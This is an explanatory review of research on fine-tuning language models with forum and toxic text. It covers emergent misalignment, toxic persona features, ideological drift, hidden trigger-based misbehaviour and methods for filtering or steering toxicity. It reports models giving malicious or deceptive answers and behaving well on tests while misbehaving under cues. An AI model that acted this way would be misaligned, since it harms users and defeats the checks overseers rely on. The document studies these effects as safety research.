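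Three control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough. Models tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but rarely volunteered harm elsewhere. The insecure-code models, by contrast, tended to refuse openly harmful requests and give malicious answers to harmless ones. In the third control, the training code was still insecure, but the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class, and most of the effect disappeared. Since the code was the same, the apparent intent behind it seems to matter.

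Emergent misalignment also occurs in base models. When Betley and colleagues tuned a Qwen base model on the insecure code, it answered every question with more code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program. The model then gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version of Qwen did in the same test. Starting from a base model therefore avoids lost refusals but may not prevent emergent misalignment.

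### What kind of author writes like this

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of author a model imitates. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters whose words appear in the training text. Fine-tuning then favours the kind most likely to have written the new examples.

Suppose a model gives a 99% probability to a careful author and 1% to a malicious one. The malicious author puts a security flaw in half of their programs, and the careful author does so by mistake in 5%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of a malicious author by ten, so two raise the probability from 1% to about 50%. If the user asks for the flaws, both authors supply them and the odds stay the same. Training adjusts weights gradually and does not do this calculation explicitly, but the example fits the results of the control experiments.

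In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity rose after tuning on bad advice, then added each feature's direction in turn to the original model's internal activity as it wrote. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less malicious.

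Several of the other nine most influential features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and scathing reviews. Many forums are full of both, so tuning on one could plausibly strengthen these features even if few members are malicious, though the study did not test this.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

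Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the harm depends on the question, whereas an evil persona that took over everywhere would cause harm on every subject. Before tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was from its activity on the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Untuned models told to be evil showed no consistent relationship of this kind.

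The format of the training data mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues also did not find one direction that controls the effect in every model. Removing a direction taken from a model tuned on insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3% in a model tuned on bad medical advice. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

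These results suggest that a forum-tuned model would misbehave most on questions that resemble the forum's threads, so a standard test with plainly worded questions could miss much of the harm. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in models tuned on code. Asking for answers in a Python format exposed misalignment even in models that had seemed unaffected.

### Whether human-written text has the same effect

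Nearly all of this evidence comes from training examples that language models wrote. OpenAI's researchers also tried examples people wrote, including vulnerable functions from public software, wrong solutions to mathematics problems and flawed answers to general questions. For comparison, they used secure functions and good answers.

The safety-trained GPT-4o began giving some misaligned answers, often within ten training steps, but it became incoherent at the same time. Once Wang and colleagues excluded versions that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Bad human-written data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than good data, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. One answer was closer to a forum joke than to malice. Asked how to keep a neighbour off a lawn, a model tuned on harmless Python functions suggested a polite request, then a sign,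 then urinating on the lawn every morning.

The results were less reassuring for a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before further tuning, 7% of its answers were already misaligned, and about half of these recommended suicide to people with everyday problems. Tuning on harmless human-written data, or on synthetic examples of cheating at programming tests, raised that rate as much as threefold. Most of the misaligned answers fell into the same few types as before. Tuning on ordinary text can therefore make a model's existing faults more frequent, so anyone building a forum model from an assistant without restrictions should test it for such faults first.

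These datasets contained answers and code, not forum abuse, and Wang and colleagues do not rule out that more clearly malicious human writing could cause emergent misalignment. The share of bad examples also matters. In their experiments with synthetic data, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only when three quarters of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of examples were bad. A forum where 10% of posts are abusive would be above that level but below those at which misalignment appeared, although insulting another member differs from giving a user bad advice.

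Vetter and colleagues used web pages, which are closer to forum text. They ranked a million pages by how strongly each activated the features that cause misalignment. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fan pages about fictional characters. Some were about villains or domination, while others shared only a mocking tone. They cleaned up 1,000 high-ranking pages, had a model write a matching request for each, and tuned assistants on the pairs. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers based on the same pages.

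| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written answers based on those pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written pages do not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The difference between human-written pages and model-written answers is smaller than it appears, because incoherent answers could not count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9% were misaligned after training on human-written pages and 7% after training on model-written answers. For Gemma 3, the figures were 7% and 12%. But when Gemma 3 was trained on 500 human-written pages with smaller weight updates, it stayed almost fully coherent, and only 0.8% of its answers were misaligned.

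The content of the model-written answers accounts for part of their effect. When GPT-4o-mini based its answers on randomly chosen pages instead, misalignment was about 4% in both Gemma models. The study doesn't establish whether the rest of the effect comes from the question-and-answer format or from the way language models phrase things. This gap is important for forums because a forum reply usually answers somebody, whereas a blog post is an odd reply to any request. Forum threads could be riskier than other web text if the format is responsible, but they should be fairly safe if the cause is machine phrasing.

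A controlled study of an assistant tuned on forum abuse would help settle the question. A 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen assistant that might be suitable already exists. Featherless' model page, *davidafrica/qwen2.5-fourchan_s1098_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026), describes it as a research model trained "bad on purpose", and the name suggests it was trained on 4chan data. However, the page gives no test results, and there appears to be no published study of the model.

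### Swearing without malice

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports an experiment on swearing that separates a forum's style from its content. Llama 3.1 8B first described randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. Another model then rewrote the answers with frequent swearing while keeping them factual and helpful. Two models checked the rewrites and rejected any that added speculation, hostility to the reader or contempt for a group. About 2,000 rewrites passed both checks.

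The author tuned one copy of Llama on the profane answers and another on the original polite ones, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code study. The profane copy's answers were coarse and sometimes confused. Several of its plans for ruling the world consisted of far-left economic policies, justified by their benefits to people.

An automatic judge rated many of these answers as severely misaligned, but often because of their profanity. It gave a harmless but profane description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. Switching to another judge model and telling it to ignore swearing reduced the bias but did not remove it. The new judge still gave 0 to a rude answer that asked a bored user what exactly was boring them.

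The author then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and judged only about ten to be clearly malicious and two more to be merely selfish. One of the nastier answers was a demand to know where a woman who had left was now living. The copy tuned on polite answers gave no malicious answers, so swearing did have some harmful effect. Even the harmful answers read like those of an unpleasant person who swears a lot, not like the cartoonishly evil answers of the insecure-code models. This fits the idea that tuning changes the kind of author a model imitates.

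The evidence comes from one small model and mostly one reviewer, with family members checking ten of the ratings. The post does not give the total number of answers, so the rate of malicious ones cannot be calculated. Still, the judge evidently shared the toxicity classifiers' bias against swearing, so if a forum's members swear, an automatic misalignment score may mostly measure how well the model has learned to swear.

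### Opinions on subjects the data never mentioned

Tuning on one topic can also shift a model's political leaning on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and had passed a moderation check. After tuning, the model's responses shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which the training data covered. Tuning on answers about music had similar effects, as did tuning on 50 pieces of workplace advice written like a consultant's guidance on diversity. The workplace advice moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

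The researchers also used two sets of 85 prompts, one to look for extreme right-wing views and the other for extreme left-wing views. Many of the prompts were leading. The table shows the average extremity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is for a model tuned on pseudoscientific answers to questions about food safety.

| Tuning data | Extremity on right-wing prompts | Extremity on left-wing prompts |
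|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The right-leaning data made the model more extreme on both sets, so ideology cannot fully explain the increase. Part of the increase probably comes from a greater tendency to go along with leading prompts. But the model tuned on right-leaning economics also gave extreme answers 28% of the time when the researchers simply asked it about various social groups, while the original model gave none.

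Graham and colleagues describe fine-tuning as amplifying ideology, but they compare it with prompting, not with the training data. They put five training examples in the original model's prompt and measured how far its views moved. On new economics questions, this had nearly as much effect as fine-tuning. On other subjects, fine-tuning usually moved the model further. The economics answers used for training contain no views on race or the environment, so they provide no base rate for measuring amplification on those subjects.

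A model tuned on a country music forum might likewise express conservative views on subjects the members never discuss. Only a survey of the members could show whether they hold those views or the model is reproducing a stereotype. Real forums may have a weaker effect than these datasets, which researchers generated with language models to have a consistent slant and used for four training passes. The effect was also smaller in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. On an independent set of opinion questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning tuning and to 0.07 after left-leaning tuning.

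### Different kinds of misalignment

A single misalignment score can hide such differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately: abuse, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, false statements and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For twelve of the datasets, they also tuned models on the same prompts with good answers.

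If r is the rate of a behaviour before tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the benchmark reports

Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 10% to 30% gives 0.22, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5. Behaviours that were already common can therefore show large values after modest increases. Deception, which had the largest shift on nine of the thirteen datasets, started at rates between 46% and 70%.

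The average shift across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen's near-zero result may be due to its unusual design, which kept the LoRA adapters from reaching part of the network.

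Domingues and colleagues also scored the models on the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. This older score tracked the overall size of the change well, but not which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of tuned models with identical older scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Models tuned on insecure code had an average older score of zero, even though discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18.

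The benchmark leaves out test questions about the training data's subject, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it is not emergent. The equivalent for a forum-tuned model would be to expect abuse and test for changes in deception, discrimination or dangerous advice. This would distinguish a model that has only learned to be abusive from one that has also become untrustworthy.

### Remedies and their limits

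A short period of retraining can undo much emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had been tuned on insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered it to 0.5%. Some harmful behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after longer retraining.

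The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. That could help with a forum model, since retraining on an unrelated subject might remove the broader harm and leave more of the forum's style. Nobody appears to have tested this. A coarse but mostly harmless persona might respond differently to such retraining, according to the write-up of the profanity experiment. Retraining also does not fix every kind of change, since general instruction data repaired only part of the damage from popular tweets.

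Mixing ordinary examples into the tuning data is another option. When Graham and colleagues combined their economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten subjects tested, while the right-leaning model differed on only two. Stopping the training early is less promising, because in the insecure-code experiments Betley and colleagues found no clear point at which a model had learned the task but had not started to become misaligned.

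Good examples may help more if they come before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. When asked to choose what an AI would do in various scenarios, the ordinary model picked the harmful option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, but adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI, which made up roughly 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. Much of the benefit remained when this material was added only in the last tenth of training. The study tested models' predictions of how an AI would behave, so it does not show that similar additions would protect a model from a forum's influence.

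During tuning, a trainer can also use the prompt to explain the bad text, a method called inoculation prompting. For a forum archive, the prompt might tell the model to write as a member of that forum. The model would then learn from the abuse how forum members write, rather than how to answer everyone else. The control experiment in which users asked for insecure code supports this idea, since their request prevented most of the misalignment even though the code was the same.

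The harmful behaviour may remain but appear only in certain contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some common remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved in response to particular cues. Betley and colleagues had also trained models to be misaligned only when a chosen trigger was present. A forum model tuned with an explanatory prompt might similarly behave well until someone pastes in a thread or writes in the forum's slang. That is acceptable in a research simulation, where the forum's behaviour should appear on request, but it could be dangerous in a public assistant. An evaluator should therefore test the model with and without the training prompt, and with ordinary questions written in the forum's style.

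## Removing toxic data while keeping a community's voice

Trainers who want a model to write like a forum's members without being abusive can delete the abusive posts before fine-tuning. But the word list or classifier they use to find those posts will also remove some harmless ones, likely including posts in dialect, in-jokes with rude words, angry complaints about real wrongs and members' accounts of being abused.

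In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters for cleaning training data and three guard models on sentences from the web. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. They wanted to keep 16 sentences because they were first-person testimony and 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters would probably do better on a random sample. The filters also let hostile text through. All four passed 2,948 sentences that one guard model flagged as toxic or demeaning.

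### How a filter thins out one group's posts

Suppose a forum has 8,000 posts by group A and 2,000 by group B, whose members often write in their own dialect. In each group, 10% of posts are toxic, and a filter catches 80% of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless posts and 25% of B's. Sap and colleagues measured false-positive rates similar to these for one classifier on tweets in two varieties of English.

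| | Group A | Group B | Whole forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts before filtering | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Toxic posts deleted | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Harmless posts deleted | 360 | 450 | 810 |
| Posts left | 7,000 | 1,390 | 8,390 |
| Toxic posts left | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The filter cuts the toxic share from 10% to 2.4%, but just over half of the posts it deletes are harmless. Group B's share of the archive falls from 20% to 16.6%. The loss is proportionally larger for its dialect, because the dialect triggers the false alarms. If 600 of B's harmless posts are in dialect and 360 of the 450 false alarms fall on them, dialect posts drop from 6% of the archive to 2.9%. A model that learned the cleaned archive perfectly would use the dialect less than half as often as the forum does.

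Which group loses posts depends on the filter. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks vocabulary associated with trans people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared many filters, and all those designed to catch harmful content removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

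### Early experiments with filtered models

The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models small by present standards. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2. One was to fine-tune it on non-toxic comments, much as a trainer with a cleaned forum archive would. The others intervened while the model was generating text or chose among finished outputs.

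Detoxified models became worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those in African American English or those that mentioned minorities. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities, compared with 2.1 on tweets in English typical of white users. With another, as the intervention was gradually strengthened, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the level for English typical of white users to almost 400 times. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

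Part of the general rise in perplexity came from detoxifying the models with website comments but testing them on tweets. A trainer who uses text from the same forum for both steps would avoid this mismatch, but the classifier would still be biased against the dialect.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web pages, after removing pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. The second column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 25 unprompted texts was toxic. The last two columns give the loss per token on new pages that Perspective scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

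| Pages kept | Chance of a toxic text | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 9% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 11% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 4% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Even the mildest filter made the model much worse at predicting the most toxic pages, but hardly affected its predictions of the least toxic ones. The filter is meant to do this, but the most toxic pages also include harmless text that Perspective misjudged as toxic. The model's loss rose more on text about women actors than on text about men, and more on African American English than on English typical of white users.

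Filtering also made the toxicity scores less reliable. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most outputs with scores above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A classifier could therefore overstate the toxicity of a forum model trained on cleaned data.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. Removing toxic pages reduced toxic output, but it also reduced the models' ability to recognise toxicity after further training for that task. The strictest filter left 61% of the data and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, though having less data may explain part of this. Removing the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores improved question answering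 by 1.7% and produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering for quality, which keeps only well-written text, made models more toxic, so it could not replace a toxicity filter. They also found that books scored high on both quality and toxicity.

These models were never trained on the deleted text. A forum model starts from a base model already trained on a great deal of slang and dialect, so deleting posts before fine-tuning should do less harm to its understanding of them. The deletions would still change how often the model uses the dialect.

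### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to detoxify afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web pages and added posts from the /pol/ archive, which made up 0% to 25% of the total in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice. They describe the 4chan text as almost completely toxic, although Papasavva and colleagues found that only 37% of posts scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

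The experiment is based on the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in that activity, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers trained a tiny model on artificial sequences and found that a sequence overlapped less with others as it became more common. If the same is true of toxicity, a model that has seen little toxic text will mix it up with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage those concepts too.

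Results from the larger models give some support to this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained with none, and more heads yielded especially accurate classifiers.

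The main method of detoxification was steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes but leaves its weights alone. The software takes the 30 heads that best detect toxicity and, for each, finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. At every token it shifts the head's activity h away from toxicity. In simplified form,

h′ = h + αv

where v points towards harmless text and α sets the strength. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, called weak, medium and strong in the table. They also tried a polite instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

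They tested each model on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of texts about minority groups. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Each cell gives the clean model first and the model with 10% 4chan data second.

| Treatment | RTP toxicity | ToxiGen toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 / 46.1 | 41.4 / 49.5 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
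| Polite instruction | 31.0 / 24.8 | 32.1 / 29.1 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 / 20.1 | 36.3 / 16.3 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 / 14.3 | 28.3 / 8.2 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 / 7.1 | 19.8 / 2.6 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 / 25.8 | 39.3 / 37.6 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 29.7 / 13.0 | 38.9 / 27.5 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without steering, the 4chan data made the model considerably more toxic. Strong steering brought its RTP score down to 7, against 13 for the clean model, but raised its loss to 3.23. That is a perplexity of about 25, compared with 18 for the strongly steered clean model and 14 before steering. Weak steering is more attractive because it lowered the 4chan model's score from 46 to 20, below the clean model's 25, and hardly affected the loss.

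Comparing the two models at the same steering strength slightly overstates the benefit of the 4chan data, because steering raises that model's loss more. At a similar loss, the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have nearly the same RTP score (14.3 and 13.3), though the 4chan model still does clearly better on ToxiGen. Preference training may provide the stronger result, since it cut the 4chan model's RTP score to 13 with little rise in loss.

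With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose above that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers also attacked each model with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This might not work for fine-tuning on a forum. The Olmo models were trained on 4chan data while they were still forming their concepts, whereas fine-tuning briefly adjusts a model that has already formed them. Forum posts also usually make up all of the fine-tuning data, far more than the 10% that worked best. Li and colleagues aimed to make a general model less toxic, and they did not test whether the steered model still sounded like 4chan. Its low loss on web text is weak evidence that it did.

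### Deleting or rewriting posts

Deleting toxic posts lowers their base rate before training. In the example with two groups, a model that matched the cleaned archive would produce toxic text at 0.24 times the original archive's rate. Deletion also takes the least compute of the options, since the trainer runs a classifier once and then trains on less text. The damage to the community's voice depends on how many harmless posts the classifier flags by mistake and how much of the forum's ordinary jargon appears in its abusive posts.

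Deleting smaller pieces of text may preserve more of a community's voice. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, with less harm to other abilities. Toxicity could be harder to isolate this way when it is implicit.

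Rewriting keeps the post and changes the offensive part. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove the toxicity from 100,000 pairs of /pol/ messages and keep any facts. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations Gemini invented. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals and much more varied than the invented ones.

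Jiang and colleagues then tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages. A detector, also a Gemini model, failed to recognise its replies as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4% before tuning. This is evidence of a more human style, but not necessarily of /pol/'s style, because the researchers did not compare the model with one tuned on the original messages. They also estimate that rewriting could take up to a third as much computing as a full training run on the same data, though smaller models would reduce this.

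*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to find and rewrite only the toxic parts of each text. Training GPT-2, an older model, on the result lowered its chance of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. The method should preserve more of members' wording than rewriting whole posts, but it still replaces some of it with a machine's.

### Giving toxic posts less weight

Instead of deleting flagged posts, a trainer can make them count for less. If a perfect classifier flags a share r of posts and the trainer multiplies their weight by w, their new share is

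wr ÷ (wr + 1 − r)

With r = 10% and w = 0.5, this is 5.3%. In the two-group example, halving the weight of flagged posts would lower the toxic share from 10% to 6.5% and the dialect's share from 6% to 4.6%. Deleting those posts would lower the shares to 2.4% and 2.9%, so halving their weight keeps more of the dialect but reduces abuse less.

The evidence for gradual weighting is not encouraging. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch with several objectives. Two of the objectives, which gave more weight to less toxic sentences, reduced toxicity only slightly and made the models significantly worse in general.

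A more promising method keeps toxic text in the model's input but reduces its weight in the loss to zero. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They excluded from the loss any sentence that a classifier labeled possibly or definitely toxic, so the model learned to predict what people write after abuse without learning to predict the abuse itself.

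The resulting model recognised toxicity better than one trained normally on the same text and produced much less of it. It also kept its command of ordinary Reddit language.

| Training on Reddit documents | Perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text |
|---|---|
| None | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 17.19 |
| Everything | 17.41 |
| Everything, with toxic sentences left out of the loss | 17.14 |
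| Everything, with a penalty for predicting toxic sentences | 17.91 |

The first four rows suggest that leaving toxic sentences out of the loss barely weakens the community's voice, at least in posts that the classifier considers harmless. Penalising those sentences weakened it somewhat, perhaps by pushing the model away from Reddit's language in general. On a forum, leaving abuse out of the loss would keep it as context for the calm replies to it, whereas deleting it would remove the posts they answer. The method needs only a classifier and an ordinary training run. However, Wang and colleagues measured toxicity in text generated by always picking the most likely token, which can hide a less common register.

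### Labelling posts so that either register is available

Korbak and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the text and labelling it. They put one marker before each sentence that the classifier Detoxify considered acceptable and another before each toxic one, then started generation with the marker for acceptable text. The output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. The model trained with labels did about as well on general tests, but its output was slightly less varied.

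Labels would let users of a forum model choose how much of its output is toxic. Suppose that 80% of the posts it generates under an abusive label are toxic, compared with 2% under a civil label. Using the abusive label for about 10.3% of posts would make 10% of all posts toxic, and never using it would make 2% toxic. A researcher and a company could therefore use the same model at different settings. However, the labels would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier marks harmless dialect as abusive, using the civil label will also make that dialect rarer. Xu and colleagues expected this kind of model to show the same bias as the methods they tested.

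Labelling takes little more than one pass with a classifier, but it works less well when it starts late. Korbak and colleagues trained some models without labels until the last half or the last tenth of training. Both groups ended up more toxic than models trained with labels throughout. Forum tuning also adds labels only at the end. Labelling also helps less against hostile prompts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two labelling schemes roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but lowered the RTP score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

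Labels are also a poor safeguard in a model that anyone can download, because a user can simply ask for the abusive register.

### Steering or filtering the output

Both methods leave the archive and the tuned weights unchanged, so a researcher can switch either method off and measure the model's original rate of toxic output. Steering needs access to the model's internal activity and a set of labelled examples, but it adds little computation per token. However, its constant push away from toxicity also affects non-toxic posts, and may suppress slang that the model associates with hostility.

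*GAPS* (2026) tests steering that acts only when the text so far is toxic. At the same level of toxicity, two existing methods of this kind had lower perplexity than constant steering, and adding GAPS matched or improved their results. On a forum, this would mainly make abuse less likely to draw more abuse, while leaving friendly threads alone. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) instead adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt, so it needs neither retraining nor a separately trained steering component.

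An output filter is simpler. The model writes a post, a classifier scores it, and the model writes another if the score is too high. Welbl and colleagues allowed up to four attempts and returned the least toxic if none passed. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 16% to 1% without a prompt, but only from 87% to 31% with toxic prompts. Retries help less when the classifier flags more of the model's posts. If it flags 10%, four attempts will all fail once in 10,000 times. In a hostile thread where it flags 80%, they will all fail 41% of the time.

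Each retry requires another generation, and the filter discards harmless posts as readily as deletion would. Standard measures of model quality can fail to reflect how many harmless posts are discarded. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter could reject three quarters of the posts about one minority and raise the loss on a fifty-token post about them by at most 0.028 per token. An evaluator should count how many posts about each group, or in each dialect, survive the filter.

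### Whose standard should apply

Researchers who study a forum have good reason to want the unaltered record. If they clean the archive with a classifier, the classifier's systematic errors will affect the data they study, and a moderation tool tested on a simulation built from the cleaned archive will look better than it is. Li and colleagues also warn that leaving out certain data could have unintended consequences when a model is meant to play a role or simulate people. But researchers can use the full record without publishing a model that anyone can use to generate abuse.

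Members may object that they didn't write the abuse. If a few regulars write most of it, weighting posts by author addresses this objection more directly than a toxicity filter does. Members may also dislike what a filter removes. In interviews for *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), six Reddit moderators said that their communities' language confuses automatic toxicity detection. One, from a gaming subreddit, pointed out that phrases that look toxic can be praise.

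An unfiltered model can repeat a forum's abuse of the people it targets, while a badly filtered one may barely mention them. Xu and colleagues argue that detoxified models can force speakers of minority dialects to change how they write in order to be understood. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult affected groups about how training data represents them. Consultation matters especially for forums, because the targets are often not members and have no say in the forum's rules.

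Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model cannot safely use reclaimed slurs as a member of the group could, because it has no identity of its own. They accept that some applications are exceptions. A simulation of a community that uses these words among friends is a plausible exception, but a public chatbot is not, because its deployers have to answer for what it tells strangers.

Many researchers now want communities to set their own standards. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether models can predict which comments a Reddit community values. Ranking comments by low toxicity did slightly worse than chance (0.45 against 0.5), and models trained on the community's own data beat models trained across communities. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) describes earlier work that found some norms shared across most of Reddit,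 some shared by a group of related subreddits and some specific to a single subreddit. A trainer therefore also has to decide which subreddits to count as part of the community.

The simplest way to give a community control is to let it choose the cut-off score, but this cannot correct a bias between groups. In the two-group example, a cut-off high enough to keep B's dialect would also keep some of A's abuse. The moderators found adjustable thresholds useful, but one still wanted a model that accounted for the community's vocabulary and past removals.

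Written rules are more flexible. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small classifier that takes a question in plain language, such as whether a post breaks a rule, and returns a score. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applies this classifier to the policy of Bluesky, a social network, by asking ten questions about each post. A forum could write a rule that allows friendly insults and forbids threats. It would need to check the results by hand, because *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that general language models are only moderately accurate at enforcing Reddit communities' rules and struggle with rules about anything other than incivility and hate speech.

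Local rules suit a forum whose members mostly reject its abuse, but on a board such as /pol/ they might permit nearly everything the board's targets object to. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) recommends letting gaming communities write their own policies while the platform keeps some core protections, and the deployer of a forum model could do the same. The choice of method also depends on how the deployer releases the model. An output filter is enough if users can reach the model only through the deployer's service, and it leaves the full model available to researchers. If the deployer publishes the weights, users can remove the filter, so the protection has to come from training.
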